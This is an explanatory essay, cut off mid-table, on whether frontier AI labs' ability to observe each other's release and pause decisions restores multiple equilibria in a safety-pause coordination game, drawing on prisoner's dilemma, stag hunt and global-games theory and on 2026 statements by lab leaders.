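# Does seeing rivals' release and pause decisions bring back multiple equilibria in a frontier AI safety pause?

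## The pause decision as a game with more than one stable outcome

A frontier AI safety pause is a decision by frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to stop or slow development, or to hold back a release, for safety reasons. What a lab gives up by pausing and what the pause achieves both depend on what the other labs do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the leaders of American AI were coming to think that they might soon have to slow down, but that none of them could risk doing it alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development.

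In game theory, a global game models decisions whose results depend on what others decide, when each player has a private and slightly inaccurate reading of the facts. It usually predicts a single outcome, even where perfectly shared information would allow several. That prediction assumes that players cannot see one another's moves, so it may not hold for labs that watch each other's releases, delays and pauses.

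### Two labs and three payoff tables

The game has two *players*, labs A and B. Each chooses between two *actions*, pausing and racing, where racing means carrying on at full speed. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a lab, all things considered, including the lab's own view of the danger. A lab's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other lab does. An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither lab gains by changing its action alone, even if both dislike the outcome.

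In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma from the Axios headline.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does (game theorists say that it *dominates* pausing), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both paused. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to decide this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Watching the rival therefore changes nothing when the labs play this game once, because a lab that sees its rival pause still prefers 4 to 3.

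A policy document from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives one reason why the lone pauser does so badly. If one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but racing ahead of a paused rival is worth 2 to a lab instead of 4, perhaps because the lone racer is also exposed to the dangers of what it builds.

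| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A's best response is now to copy B, pausing if B pauses (3 against 2) and racing if B races (1 against 0). Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both equilibria. Both labs prefer joint pausing, and neither gains by breaking it, but a lab that doubts its rival will pause may race anyway. If A thinks that B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should therefore pause only if p is above one half. In a third equilibrium, each lab pauses with probability one half, but this is unstable because the slightest change in either lab's expectations moves them towards one of the other two.

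The last table is the prisoner's dilemma with joint racing made so dangerous that even a lone pauser does better than it would if both raced.

| Chicken | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) illustrates this game with two drivers heading straight for each other, who can each keep going or slow down and steer around. Joint pausing is not an equilibrium, because each lab would rather race if its rival pauses (a payoff of 4 instead of 3). Joint racing is not one either, because each lab would rather pause if its rival races (1 instead of 0). If neither lab randomizes, the only equilibria are the two outcomes in which one lab pauses and the other races. Visibility would matter in this game, but it would not help bring about a joint pause. If one lab visibly commits to racing, its rival's best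 response is to pause.

So only the stag hunt has both joint pausing and joint racing as equilibria. The difference comes from how much A gains by pausing instead of racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the gain is −1 whatever B does. In chicken it is −1 if B pauses and +1 if B races. In the stag hunt it is +1 if B pauses and −1 if B races. Economists call players' actions *strategic complements* when an action becomes more attractive to each player as more of the others take it. Joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria only if the gain from pausing is positive when others pause and negative when they race. Complementarity alone does not guarantee this. If joint racing in the prisoner's dilemma gave each lab a payoff of 2 instead of 1, pausing would lower a lab's payoff by 1 if its rival paused and by 2 if its rival raced. The actions would then be complements, but racing would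 still dominate.

Fairly small changes in payoffs can turn a race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or the reverse. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races between states as both games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both from a single model of two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. A country that speeds up against a cautious rival improves its chance of arriving first but creates a risk for both countries. Suppose speeding up raises that chance from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. The gain is then 0.2 × 10, or 2. If the shared risk lowers each country's payoff by less than 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers each payoff by more than 2, joint caution becomes an equilibrium too. Joint acceleration is an equilibrium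 in either case, because once the rival has sped up, the danger is already present and holding back only gives up the lead.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the crossing point as a probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a lone builder's expected payoff falls to zero at a probability of 10% (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0), no better than if nobody builds. Above that probability, the race is a stag hunt. The tables cannot show whether the frontier labs are above it, which is an empirical question.

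Both labs in these tables are alike, and the stable outcomes can change when one player is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state leads and the other trails. Some of its cases are stag hunts, but in others the only stable outcome is for the leader to pause while the laggard races to catch up.

### The running example: many labs and a threshold

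Two players are enough for definitions, but with several labs we also have to ask how many must join a pause. The model in *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) includes that number. It describes people attacking a status quo, as in a bank run or a revolution. Here the status quo is the race, and labs attack it by pausing.

In the model, many labs choose between pausing and racing, and each is too small to noticeably change the share that pauses. This is an idealisation, since there are few frontier labs. The pause holds if the share pausing is greater than θ (theta), the *fundamental*, and collapses otherwise. If θ is 0.6, for example, more than 60% of the labs must pause. Each lab that pauses gains 1 if the pause holds. Pausing also reduces a lab's payoff by c, whether or not the pause holds. With c = 0.7, the payoffs to a single lab are as follows.

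| | The pause holds | The pause fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab pauses** | 1 − c = 0.3 | −c = −0.7 |
| **The lab races** | 0 | 0 |

If a lab thinks the pause will hold with probability p, its expected payoff from joining is 0.3p − 0.7(1 − p) = p − 0.7, so it joins only if it is more than 70% confident. A lab with no idea either way puts the odds at even and races. This makes racing *risk-dominant*, game theorists' term for the action that does better at even odds.

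The example assumes that a racing lab gets nothing from a pause that holds (the zero in the top half of the racer's row). If racers instead got the full benefit of 1 whenever the others' pause held, pausing would leave a lab 0.7 worse off than racing in every case, and the game would become a many-player prisoner's dilemma. It stays a stag hunt only if less than 0.3 of the benefit spills over to labs that kept racing. Most of the benefit must therefore go only to the labs that paused, for example as public trust or better treatment from regulators. A safer world does not count towards that share, because everyone benefits from it.

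Suppose now that θ is 0.6 and that this is *common knowledge*, meaning that every lab knows it, every lab knows that every lab knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates how this differs from everyone merely knowing something with a class of students who each know that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late, it becomes common knowledge.

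"All pause" and "none pause" are both equilibria. If every lab pauses, the share pausing is 1, which is more than 0.6, so the pause holds and each lab gets 0.3. A lab that switched to racing would get 0, so none switches. If no lab pauses, the share is 0, so the pause fails and each lab gets 0. A lab that paused alone would get −0.7, so none switches.

No outcome between everyone pausing and no one pausing is stable, leaving aside a share exactly at the threshold. If 80% of labs paused, the pause would hold and the remaining 20% would do better by joining. If only 40% paused, each pausing lab would be losing 0.7 and would do better to leave.

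The same reasoning works for any θ between 0 and 1. Outside that range, one of the equilibria disappears. If θ is below 0, the pause would hold even if no lab volunteered, perhaps because regulators were about to impose one, so pausing is best whatever the others do. If θ is 1 or more, the pause would fail even if every lab joined, perhaps because developers outside the group would carry on, so racing is best.

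In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) find the same division in a game between two investors. Each earns θ if both invest, θ − 1 from investing alone, and 0 from staying out. Their θ measures how good the investment is, so its scale is reversed. Both invest when θ is above 1, neither does when it is below 0, and either outcome is an equilibrium in between.

### Why two equilibria are a problem

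When θ is 0.6 and c is 0.7, the labs could either pause or race, and the numbers in the example aren't enough to predict which. The outcome depends on what the labs expect of one another. They pause if they expect a pause and race if they expect a race, so either expectation proves correct.

Bank runs are the textbook case of multiple equilibria. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, describe depositors who can leave their money in a bank or withdraw it early. Withdrawing pays 0, and staying pays r minus the share of depositors who withdraw, with r between 0 and 1. Staying is therefore better than withdrawing if nobody else withdraws, since it pays r, but worse if everybody else does, since it pays r − 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the bank can either survive or suffer a run with the same assets.

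A lab that hopes for a joint pause has to expect the others to pause. It can expect that only if it thinks they expect it to pause, which depends on what they think it expects of them. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. If every lab sincerely took that position, they could all pause or all race without any lab breaking its word.

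Multiple equilibria also make policy hard to judge. Suppose a government subsidy halved the cost of pausing, from 0.7 to 0.35. Each lab would then need only 35% confidence to join, but with θ known to be 0.6, both equilibria would remain, and the theory would give no reason to think a pause had become more likely. The same two equilibria also exist whether a pause needs hardly any labs (θ = 0.05) or almost all of them (θ = 0.95). Morris and Shin object to models with multiple equilibria on these grounds, because such models don't explain why beliefs shift and conflict with the intuition that worse fundamentals make bad outcomes more likely. They attribute the problem to the assumptions that the fundamentals are common knowledge and that players are certain of each other's behaviour in equilibrium. Small private doubts about θ can be enough to leave only one equilibrium.

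### Seeing capabilities, seeing actions and hearing intentions

"Labs can see each other" may mean several things, and their effects differ. It may mean that a lab learns about a rival's capabilities or payoffs, such as how strong its unreleased model is, how much computing power it has, or how much money it would lose by stopping. In the running example, this is information about θ or c. It helps a lab judge whether a pause could work, but does not show whether anyone is pausing. More of this information does not always improve safety. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which teams that know too much about a rival's progress skimp on safety, and in their own model the incentive to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level.

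Seeing a rival's actions means seeing that it has released a model, delayed one or halted a training run. In the running example, this is information about the share of labs that pause. Grafenhofer and Kuhle point out that a rival's pause is indirect evidence about θ, because the rival presumably acted on its own estimate, and also directly reveals what the rival is doing. Knowing θ does not provide that second kind of information. A lab that knows for certain that θ is 0.6 still has to guess whether the others will pause, unless it can see that 80% of them have paused and are staying paused. Abraham and colleagues call for verification on similar grounds. In all their games, a country wants to speed up if it believes that its rival will, so cooperation is more likely to last when each can credibly show the other that it is holding back.

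Stated intentions are weaker evidence, because a lab can announce a pause and then not pause, but they can still help. Grafenhofer and Kuhle mention parliaments that hold non-binding test votes and investors who sign non-binding letters of intent, both of which let people count likely supporters before anyone commits. The reliability of such a count depends on whether a player who planned to do the opposite would have said the same thing. In the stag hunt table above, a lab that has already decided to race gets 2 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival races, so it has a motive to falsely promise a pause in order to get its rival to pause. In the running example, a racing lab gets 0 whatever the others do, so it has no such motive.

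## Why noisy private information leaves only one equilibrium

In the running example, the labs may all pause or all race when every lab knows that θ is 0.6 and knows that the others know it. If each lab has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, just one of these outcomes is still an equilibrium, and when the cost of pausing is 0.7, it is the one in which all the labs race.

### The electronic mail game

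The idea began with Rubinstein's (1989) *The Electronic Mail Game*, a puzzle about messages in which two players face one of two coordination games and only one of them learns which. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, give a simple numerical version that carries over to two labs, A and B. As with the two investors in the previous section, each lab gets v if both pause, v − 1 if it pauses alone and 0 if it races. The value v is either 0.4 or −0.4, with even odds. Racing is dominant when v is −0.4. If it were common knowledge that v is 0.4, joint pausing and joint racing would both be equilibria.

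Only A observes v. If v is 0.4, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss.

Suppose B has received nothing. Either v is −0.4, which initially had probability 1/2, or v is 0.4 and A's first message was lost, which had probability 1/4. B therefore assigns probability 2/3 to v being −0.4 and A racing, so B races. Now suppose A sent its first message and got no confirmation. Either the message was lost (probability 1/4) or the confirmation was (1/8), so A assigns probability 2/3 to B having received nothing, in which case B races. Pausing would earn A at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so A races too, even though it knows that v is 0.4.

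The odds are the same at every later step, so both labs race no matter how many messages get through. After twenty messages, each lab knows that v is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels. Rubinstein concluded that a large but finite number of these levels of knowledge is very different from common knowledge.

### From lost messages to measurement error

Few real decisions depend on automatic confirmations, but nearly all involve measurement error. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that measurement error has a similar effect. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a class of games, and each player observes the chosen game with some error. In their best-known example, the payoffs are those of the two labs above, except that v can be any number and each player sees v plus its own error. When the errors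 are small, each player pauses if its reading of v is above one half and races if it is below, even though a joint pause would leave both better off at any v above 0.

Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, extended the argument to many players. They wanted to explain when speculative attacks happen, which models with two equilibria leave open. They note that, by most accounts, Europe's exchange rate system had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. In their model, when each speculator has a slightly noisy private signal about the economy, there is a single critical state. The government abandons the currency's fixed rate if the economy is at or below that state and defends the rate otherwise.

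Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the uniqueness result to a broader class of error distributions. They also found that the equilibrium remains unique when there are *sunspots*, random events that don't affect payoffs but that players might use as a cue for switching together.

### How the reasoning spreads

In the running example, suppose each lab's signal x is θ plus an error. The errors are independent across labs and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A lab has no view about θ before its signal arrives. Because c is 0.7, a lab pauses only if it is more than 70% confident that the pause will hold. A lab with signal x is 70% confident that θ is below x + 0.026.

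The argument starts from the *dominance regions*, the two ranges of θ (below 0, and 1 or above) where a lab's best choice does not depend on what the others do. A lab with a signal below −0.026 is more than 70% confident that θ is below 0, so it pauses regardless of what it expects its rivals to do. A lab with a signal above 0.974 is less than 70% confident that θ is below 1, so it races regardless of what it expects them to do.

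Labs with signals below −0.026 are certain to pause, and labs with slightly higher signals can work this out. Suppose θ is 0.05, so more than 5% of labs must pause for the pause to hold. Errors push about 6% of signals below −0.026, so the pause holds even if no other labs join. The same is true for any θ up to 0.054. Any lab with a signal below 0.028 is more than 70% confident that θ is below 0.054, so it pauses too.

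At the other end, suppose θ is 0.95. Errors give about 32% of labs signals above 0.974, and those labs race. At most 68% pause, so the pause fails. It fails for every θ above about 0.91, so labs with signals above 0.881 race as well.

Each round of reasoning rules out more behaviour, and the next round builds on it.

| Round | Certain to pause: signals below | Certain to race: signals above |
|---|---|---|
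| 1 | −0.026 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.807 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.744 |
| Limit | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The two columns converge to the same number, so only one threshold strategy remains: pause if the signal is below 0.274, otherwise race. This is the infection argument, which game theorists call iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each round removes choices that do worse than an alternative against everything the rivals might still do. Each round relies on strategic complementarity. If pausing is a lab's best choice when only the labs already certain to pause do so, it is still the best choice when more labs join them.

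The argument needs both dominance regions. If the labs were sure that a pause could never hold without volunteers, the left-hand column would have no first entry, and always racing, regardless of the signal, would remain an equilibrium alongside the threshold strategy. If they were sure that a unanimous pause could never fail, always pausing would remain an equilibrium too. Neither region has to be likely, though. The argument determines the choice of a lab with a signal of 0.5 even though that signal is ten standard deviations from both regions.

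A formula from Morris and Shin for the two-player game helps explain why such small errors matter so much. Suppose both labs read v as 0.4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.006. Each lab is then at least 99% confident that v is above 0.2, at least 99% confident that its rival is that confident, and so on through ten levels. If it were common knowledge that v was above 0.2, both labs could reasonably pause. Without that common knowledge, they both race, because 0.4 is below one half. However small the errors, and for any degree of confidence above 50%, the labs fall short of that confidence at some level.

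### Solving for the critical value

We can also directly derive the point where the two columns meet, following Grafenhofer and Kuhle. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Suppose every lab pauses when its signal is below some threshold x*.

For a given θ, the share of labs that pause is the share with signals below x*:

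share pausing = Φ((x* − θ)/σ)

This share falls as θ rises, so there is one critical value, θ*, at which the share pausing exactly equals the share required. Below θ* the pause holds, and above it the pause fails. At θ* itself,

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

A lab whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent between pausing and racing. That means its confidence that the pause will hold, which is its confidence that θ is below θ*, must equal the cost c:

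Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c

The two expressions in brackets are the same number with opposite signs. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), and therefore

θ* = 1 − c

The value of θ at which the pause fails does not depend on the size of the labs' measurement errors. With c = 0.7, the pause holds only when θ is below 0.3. The size of the errors affects only how sharply the share of labs that pause falls around that point. With σ = 0.05, about 93% of labs pause when θ is 0.2, 30% when it is 0.3 and fewer than 1% when it is 0.4.

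### What the gap costs

When θ is between 0.3 and 1, a pause would hold if every lab joined, and each lab would gain 0.3, but the labs race instead and get nothing. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens 70% of the time, so the labs lose 70% of what they would have earned with perfect coordination. In general, the fraction lost is c.

With only one equilibrium, we can now use the theory to predict what a policy would do. The subsidy in the previous section cut c from 0.7 to 0.35 but left both equilibria in place. With private signals, it raises θ* from 0.3 to 0.65, so at θ = 0.6 the labs switch from racing to pausing. If θ is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the errors are tiny, a lab's average payoff rises from 0.09 to 0.42. If the labs had kept to the old threshold, it would have risen only to about 0.2. About two-thirds of the gain therefore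 comes from the labs' changed expectations of one another, and the rest from the lower cost.

Morris and Shin separate the same two effects in a model of lenders who decide whether to renew a loan. Better collateral protects a lender if the borrower defaults, but it also makes each lender more willing to refuse renewal, so default becomes more likely.

Talking may narrow the gap. Morris and Shin describe a version of the two-player game in which players can announce their signals before choosing. Honest announcements are an equilibrium if a player that doesn't invest gains nothing from its rival investing, and the players then coordinate whenever doing so is worthwhile. But if such a player gains even a little, each player wants to persuade the other to invest, and fully honest announcements are no longer an equilibrium. The racing lab in the stag hunt table has the same motive.

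### Pauses that depend on a few labs

A quicker derivation of 1 − c also works for small numbers of labs. When a lab's signal is exactly at the threshold, its rivals pause if their signals are lower than its own. With no prior view of θ, the lab considers its signal equally likely to hold any rank among theirs, so it considers every possible share of pausing rivals, from none to all, equally likely. The chance that this share exceeds θ is 1 − θ, which equals the cost of pausing, c, when θ = 1 − c.

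Morris and Shin call this belief *Laplacian*, after Laplace's suggestion that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should treat them all alike. A lab can simply estimate θ, treat every share of pausing rivals as equally likely, and choose the better action. The belief is accurate only at the threshold. In the running example, a lab with a signal of 0.6 can be almost sure that the others are racing, but it would still make the right choice by assuming equal likelihood, since that assumption gives the pause only a 40% chance.

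With five labs, a lab at the threshold assigns probability 1/5 to each possible number of pausing rivals, from 0 to 4. If the pause needs all five labs, the lab therefore gives it a 1/5 chance of holding. Joint pausing is selected only if c is below 1/5, although every lab would gain from a joint pause at any c below 1. Here the labs' private errors may concern the costs or benefits of pausing, as long as both dominance regions exist.

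| Labs needed, out of five | Chance the pause holds, for a lab at the threshold | Pausing selected at c = 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/5 | Yes |
| 3 | 3/5 | No |
| 4 | 2/5 | No |
| 5 | 1/5 | No |

If a pause needs all n labs to take part, the limit on the cost is 1/n, so each additional lab makes the pause harder to sustain.

For two labs that must both pause, the limit is 1/2, so the theory selects the risk-dominant action. Van Damme and Carlsson proved in general that, in two-player games with two actions each, vanishing noise forces players to follow the risk dominance criterion, which the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed on other grounds. The payoffs in the previous section's stag hunt table are exactly on the boundary. If racing ahead of a paused rival were worth 2.5 instead of 2, a lab would need two-thirds confidence that its rival will pause in order to pause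 itself, and the theory would select racing. At 1.5, the lab would need only 40% confidence, and the theory would select pausing.

Real labs would not all face the same cost. A *potential function* can account for these differences. It gives each outcome a number that changes, whenever one lab switches, by exactly as much as that lab's own payoff. According to the survey by Morris and Shin, the outcome with the highest potential survives any small amount of private noise in games like this one. For a pause that needs all five labs, the potential is 1 if all of them pause and 0 otherwise, minus the costs of the labs that pause. It is 0 if nobody pauses and 1 minus the sum of the costs if everybody does. A joint pause is therefore selected if the five costs add up to less than 1. Four labs with costs of 0.1 and a leader with a cost of 0.5 would pause together, while five labs with costs of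 0.25 would race. Each lab gets a benefit of 1 from the pause, so the total benefit is 5, but the selection rule compares the total cost with only 1.

Unequal influence is harder to deal with than unequal cost. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome survives in games with any number of players and actions, provided the actions are strategic complements, but that which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the noise. Morris and Shin report a currency-market example with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on how accurate the large trader's signal is relative to the others'. The same could be true of a pause in which one lab has more influence than the rest.

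### Other small doubts select other outcomes

The main objection to the theory is that the outcome depends on the kind of error, even though the size of the errors has not mattered so far. Weinstein and Yildiz show this by changing one thing in the electronic mail game. The alternative to v = 0.4 is now 1.2, a value at which pausing is dominant. If B has received nothing, it puts two-thirds probability on v being 1.2 and A pausing, so B pauses. If A has sent a message and heard nothing back, it puts two-thirds probability on B having received nothing and pausing, so A pauses too. By the same reasoning, both labs pause however many messages get through. After twenty messages, the labs in the two versions agree about v through many levels of belief, yet they all race in the original version and all pause in the new one.

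Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives the repeated elimination of actions that are never a best response. When a game has several rationalizable actions, a suitable small change to the players' beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action. A change is small if it barely alters beliefs about payoffs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on up to some high level. Beliefs beyond that level may change in any way. An outside analyst could never learn enough levels to know which outcome to predict.

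However, the theorem does not restore two equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz also show that almost every situation, in a precise mathematical sense, has exactly one rationalizable outcome. Their objection weakens only the claim that this outcome must be the one given by θ* = 1 − c.

The economists Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris offer one reply. In the second version of the mail game, v had a one-half chance of being 1.2 before any message went out, which is not a small departure from a game in which v is 0.4. If the original payoffs must be nearly certain from the outset, no perturbation can leave joint pausing as the only equilibrium at v = 0.4, while some can still leave only racing, the risk-dominant action. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach when there really is an earlier stage at which players draw signals from a distribution they all know. But they think many situations have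 no such stage and players simply start with beliefs.

Penta (2013) questions the theorem's *richness* condition, which essentially drops all common knowledge about payoffs. Penta argues that this is a needlessly demanding test in many settings.

These replies support the formula only when the labs' uncertainty comes from a particular source. θ* = 1 − c is a reasonable prediction if each lab runs its own imperfect tests of the same quantity and all the labs know roughly how imperfect the tests are. But if a lab is unsure whether a rival has heard about a coming regulation, the prediction depends on exactly who might know what.

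More ordinary changes to the information also matter, including any signal that all the labs share. In *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues, 2015), each player also receives noisy copies of the others' signals. Acting when one's best estimate of θ is below a threshold is then no longer an equilibrium, but a threshold rule that weighs a player's own signal and the shared ones separately is an equilibrium if there is enough noise. Edmond (2018), in *Non-Laplacian beliefs in a global game with noisy signaling*, adds an informed policymaker who sends noisy signals, and finds that equilibrium beliefs depart starkly from equal likelihood.

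Players may also not know how accurate their signals are. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) gives an example in which a project succeeds only if conditions are good and more than two-thirds of players invest. Each player gets good or bad news that is correct with some unknown probability between one half and one, and each plans for the worst case. A player with bad news fears that the news is perfectly reliable, so the project will fail. A player with good news fears that the news is worthless, so half of the others have received bad news and will stay out. As a result, nobody invests. If everyone knew the news was worthless, everyone investing and nobody investing would both be equilibria. Ui finds more generally that doubts about signal quality push cautious players towards an action with a guaranteed payoff, which in the running example is racing.

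### Nobody sees anybody's action

All these models assume that no lab observes the share of labs that pause, though descriptions of the models seldom say so. That share appears in the derivation of θ*, but each lab only infers from its own reading of θ what the others are probably doing. Grafenhofer and Kuhle trace the assumption through the work of Rubinstein, of van Damme and Carlsson, and of Morris and Shin. In the mail game, the two labs exchange messages about v but learn nothing about each other's choices. In the 1998 model of currency attacks, speculators don't see how many others are attacking, although the government does before it decides whether to defend the currency.

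Better measurement of θ cannot make up for this. Grafenhofer and Kuhle show that measuring θ more precisely does not change how precisely a signal reveals the others' actions. When the errors shrink, all the signals move closer together, so a lab near the threshold still cannot tell which side of it most of its rivals are on. With c = 0.7 and almost no noise, a lab at the threshold knows that about 30% of labs must pause, but it considers every share of labs pausing, from none to all, equally likely. It would have no reason to consider them equally likely if it could count the rivals that had paused.

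## Whether the model's assumptions fit the frontier labs

The selection result assumes that pausing becomes more attractive to a lab as more of its rivals pause. It also assumes that labs have differing private estimates of the danger, and that some estimates would lead a lab to pause even if it were alone, while others would lead it to race even if every rival paused. The formula θ* = 1 − c further assumes that there are many labs and that they are alike. The first assumption, complementarity, matters most because if racing is always a lab's best choice, there is no second equilibrium for private signals to remove or visible actions to restore.

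### What lab leaders say they would do

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, only his competition with Hassabis would remain, and he was confident the two of them could work that out. On another panel, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

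In June, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so too. Its *When AI builds itself* adds that a lone pause would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who the front-runner is. In July, the employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), described each company as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", but did not ask any of them to slow down yet. One policy expert told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories did not want a pause at that point.

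The chief executives went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

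### What the statements prove

Labs in a prisoner's dilemma would say much the same. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt tabulated earlier, each lab gets 3 if all pause, 1 if all race, and 0 if it pauses alone. A lab in either game can therefore truthfully say that everyone would be better off slowing down and that it cannot slow down alone. Only the promise to pause if others do would distinguish the games. A lab whose rival pauses would keep that promise in the stag hunt, where pausing gives it 3 and racing gives it 2, but break it in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing gives it 4. A lab in the prisoner's dilemma still has reason to make the promise, since it gets 4 instead of 1 if its rival believes the promise and pauses.

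Critics have suggested other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days before its June essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A lab with these motives would have made the promises whether or not it meant to keep them, though none of this shows that the promises are false.

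The labs' requests are a little more informative. A lab in a stag hunt needs only assurance that its rivals are pausing, but in a prisoner's dilemma that assurance doesn't help, and a lab would want someone to force everyone to pause, itself included. The labs have asked for both assurance and enforcement. In its June essay, Anthropic mainly calls for ways to verify that others have stopped, which suggests a stag hunt. In his September essay, Amodei calls on governments to require other companies to match a step that Anthropic was taking on its own, and the experts whom Nolan consulted said labs wanted the same rules to bind every company. Those requests would also make sense in a prisoner's dilemma. Altman, however, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

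David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a simpler test when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season ploy. This test is too harsh, because a lab in a stag hunt would also decline to go first if it doubted that the others would follow.

### The case that racing is dominant

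Transformer and Axios both describe the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The main argument for this comes from Anthropic's essay, which warns that labs would be strongly tempted to cheat in secret, since "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". If the lead is worth more to a lab than its share of the benefits of a joint pause, the lab does better by racing when the others pause, and few people doubt that this is also true when the others race.

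As the first payoff table showed, watching a rival then can't change a lab's choice in a single play, and neither can any other information about the rival. If lab A thinks that B will pause with probability p, racing is worth 1 + 3p and pausing is worth 3p, so racing is better by 1 whatever p is. A leaked memo that raised p from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise A's expected payoff but would not change its choice. If B watches A move first, B races whether A pauses or races, so A gains nothing by setting an example. Repeated play can be different, because a lab that races today may lose its rivals' cooperation tomorrow.

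The payoffs could be even less favourable. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each per round, while two who both choose the safe one get 1 each. Joint racing is therefore better for both players within a round, and a dilemma appears only when the risk that unsafe players accumulate is included. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − r) each, where r is their accumulated risk of disaster, so joint caution is better only if r is above about 13%. Labs that put the risk lower than that would have no reason to want a joint pause or to keep to one.

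Labs may also be playing more than one game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This seems plausible for the labs. When Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so his statement is weak evidence about how OpenAI would respond to a pause.

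### When racing labs share the benefits

This objection applies to the running example, which gives a racing lab a payoff of 0 even when the pause holds. A real lab that kept racing would also benefit from the safety the pause provides, and would probably win customers from the labs that had stopped. Let b be the total value of these benefits to a lab that races while the others' pause holds.

| | The pause holds | The pause fails |
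|---|---|---|
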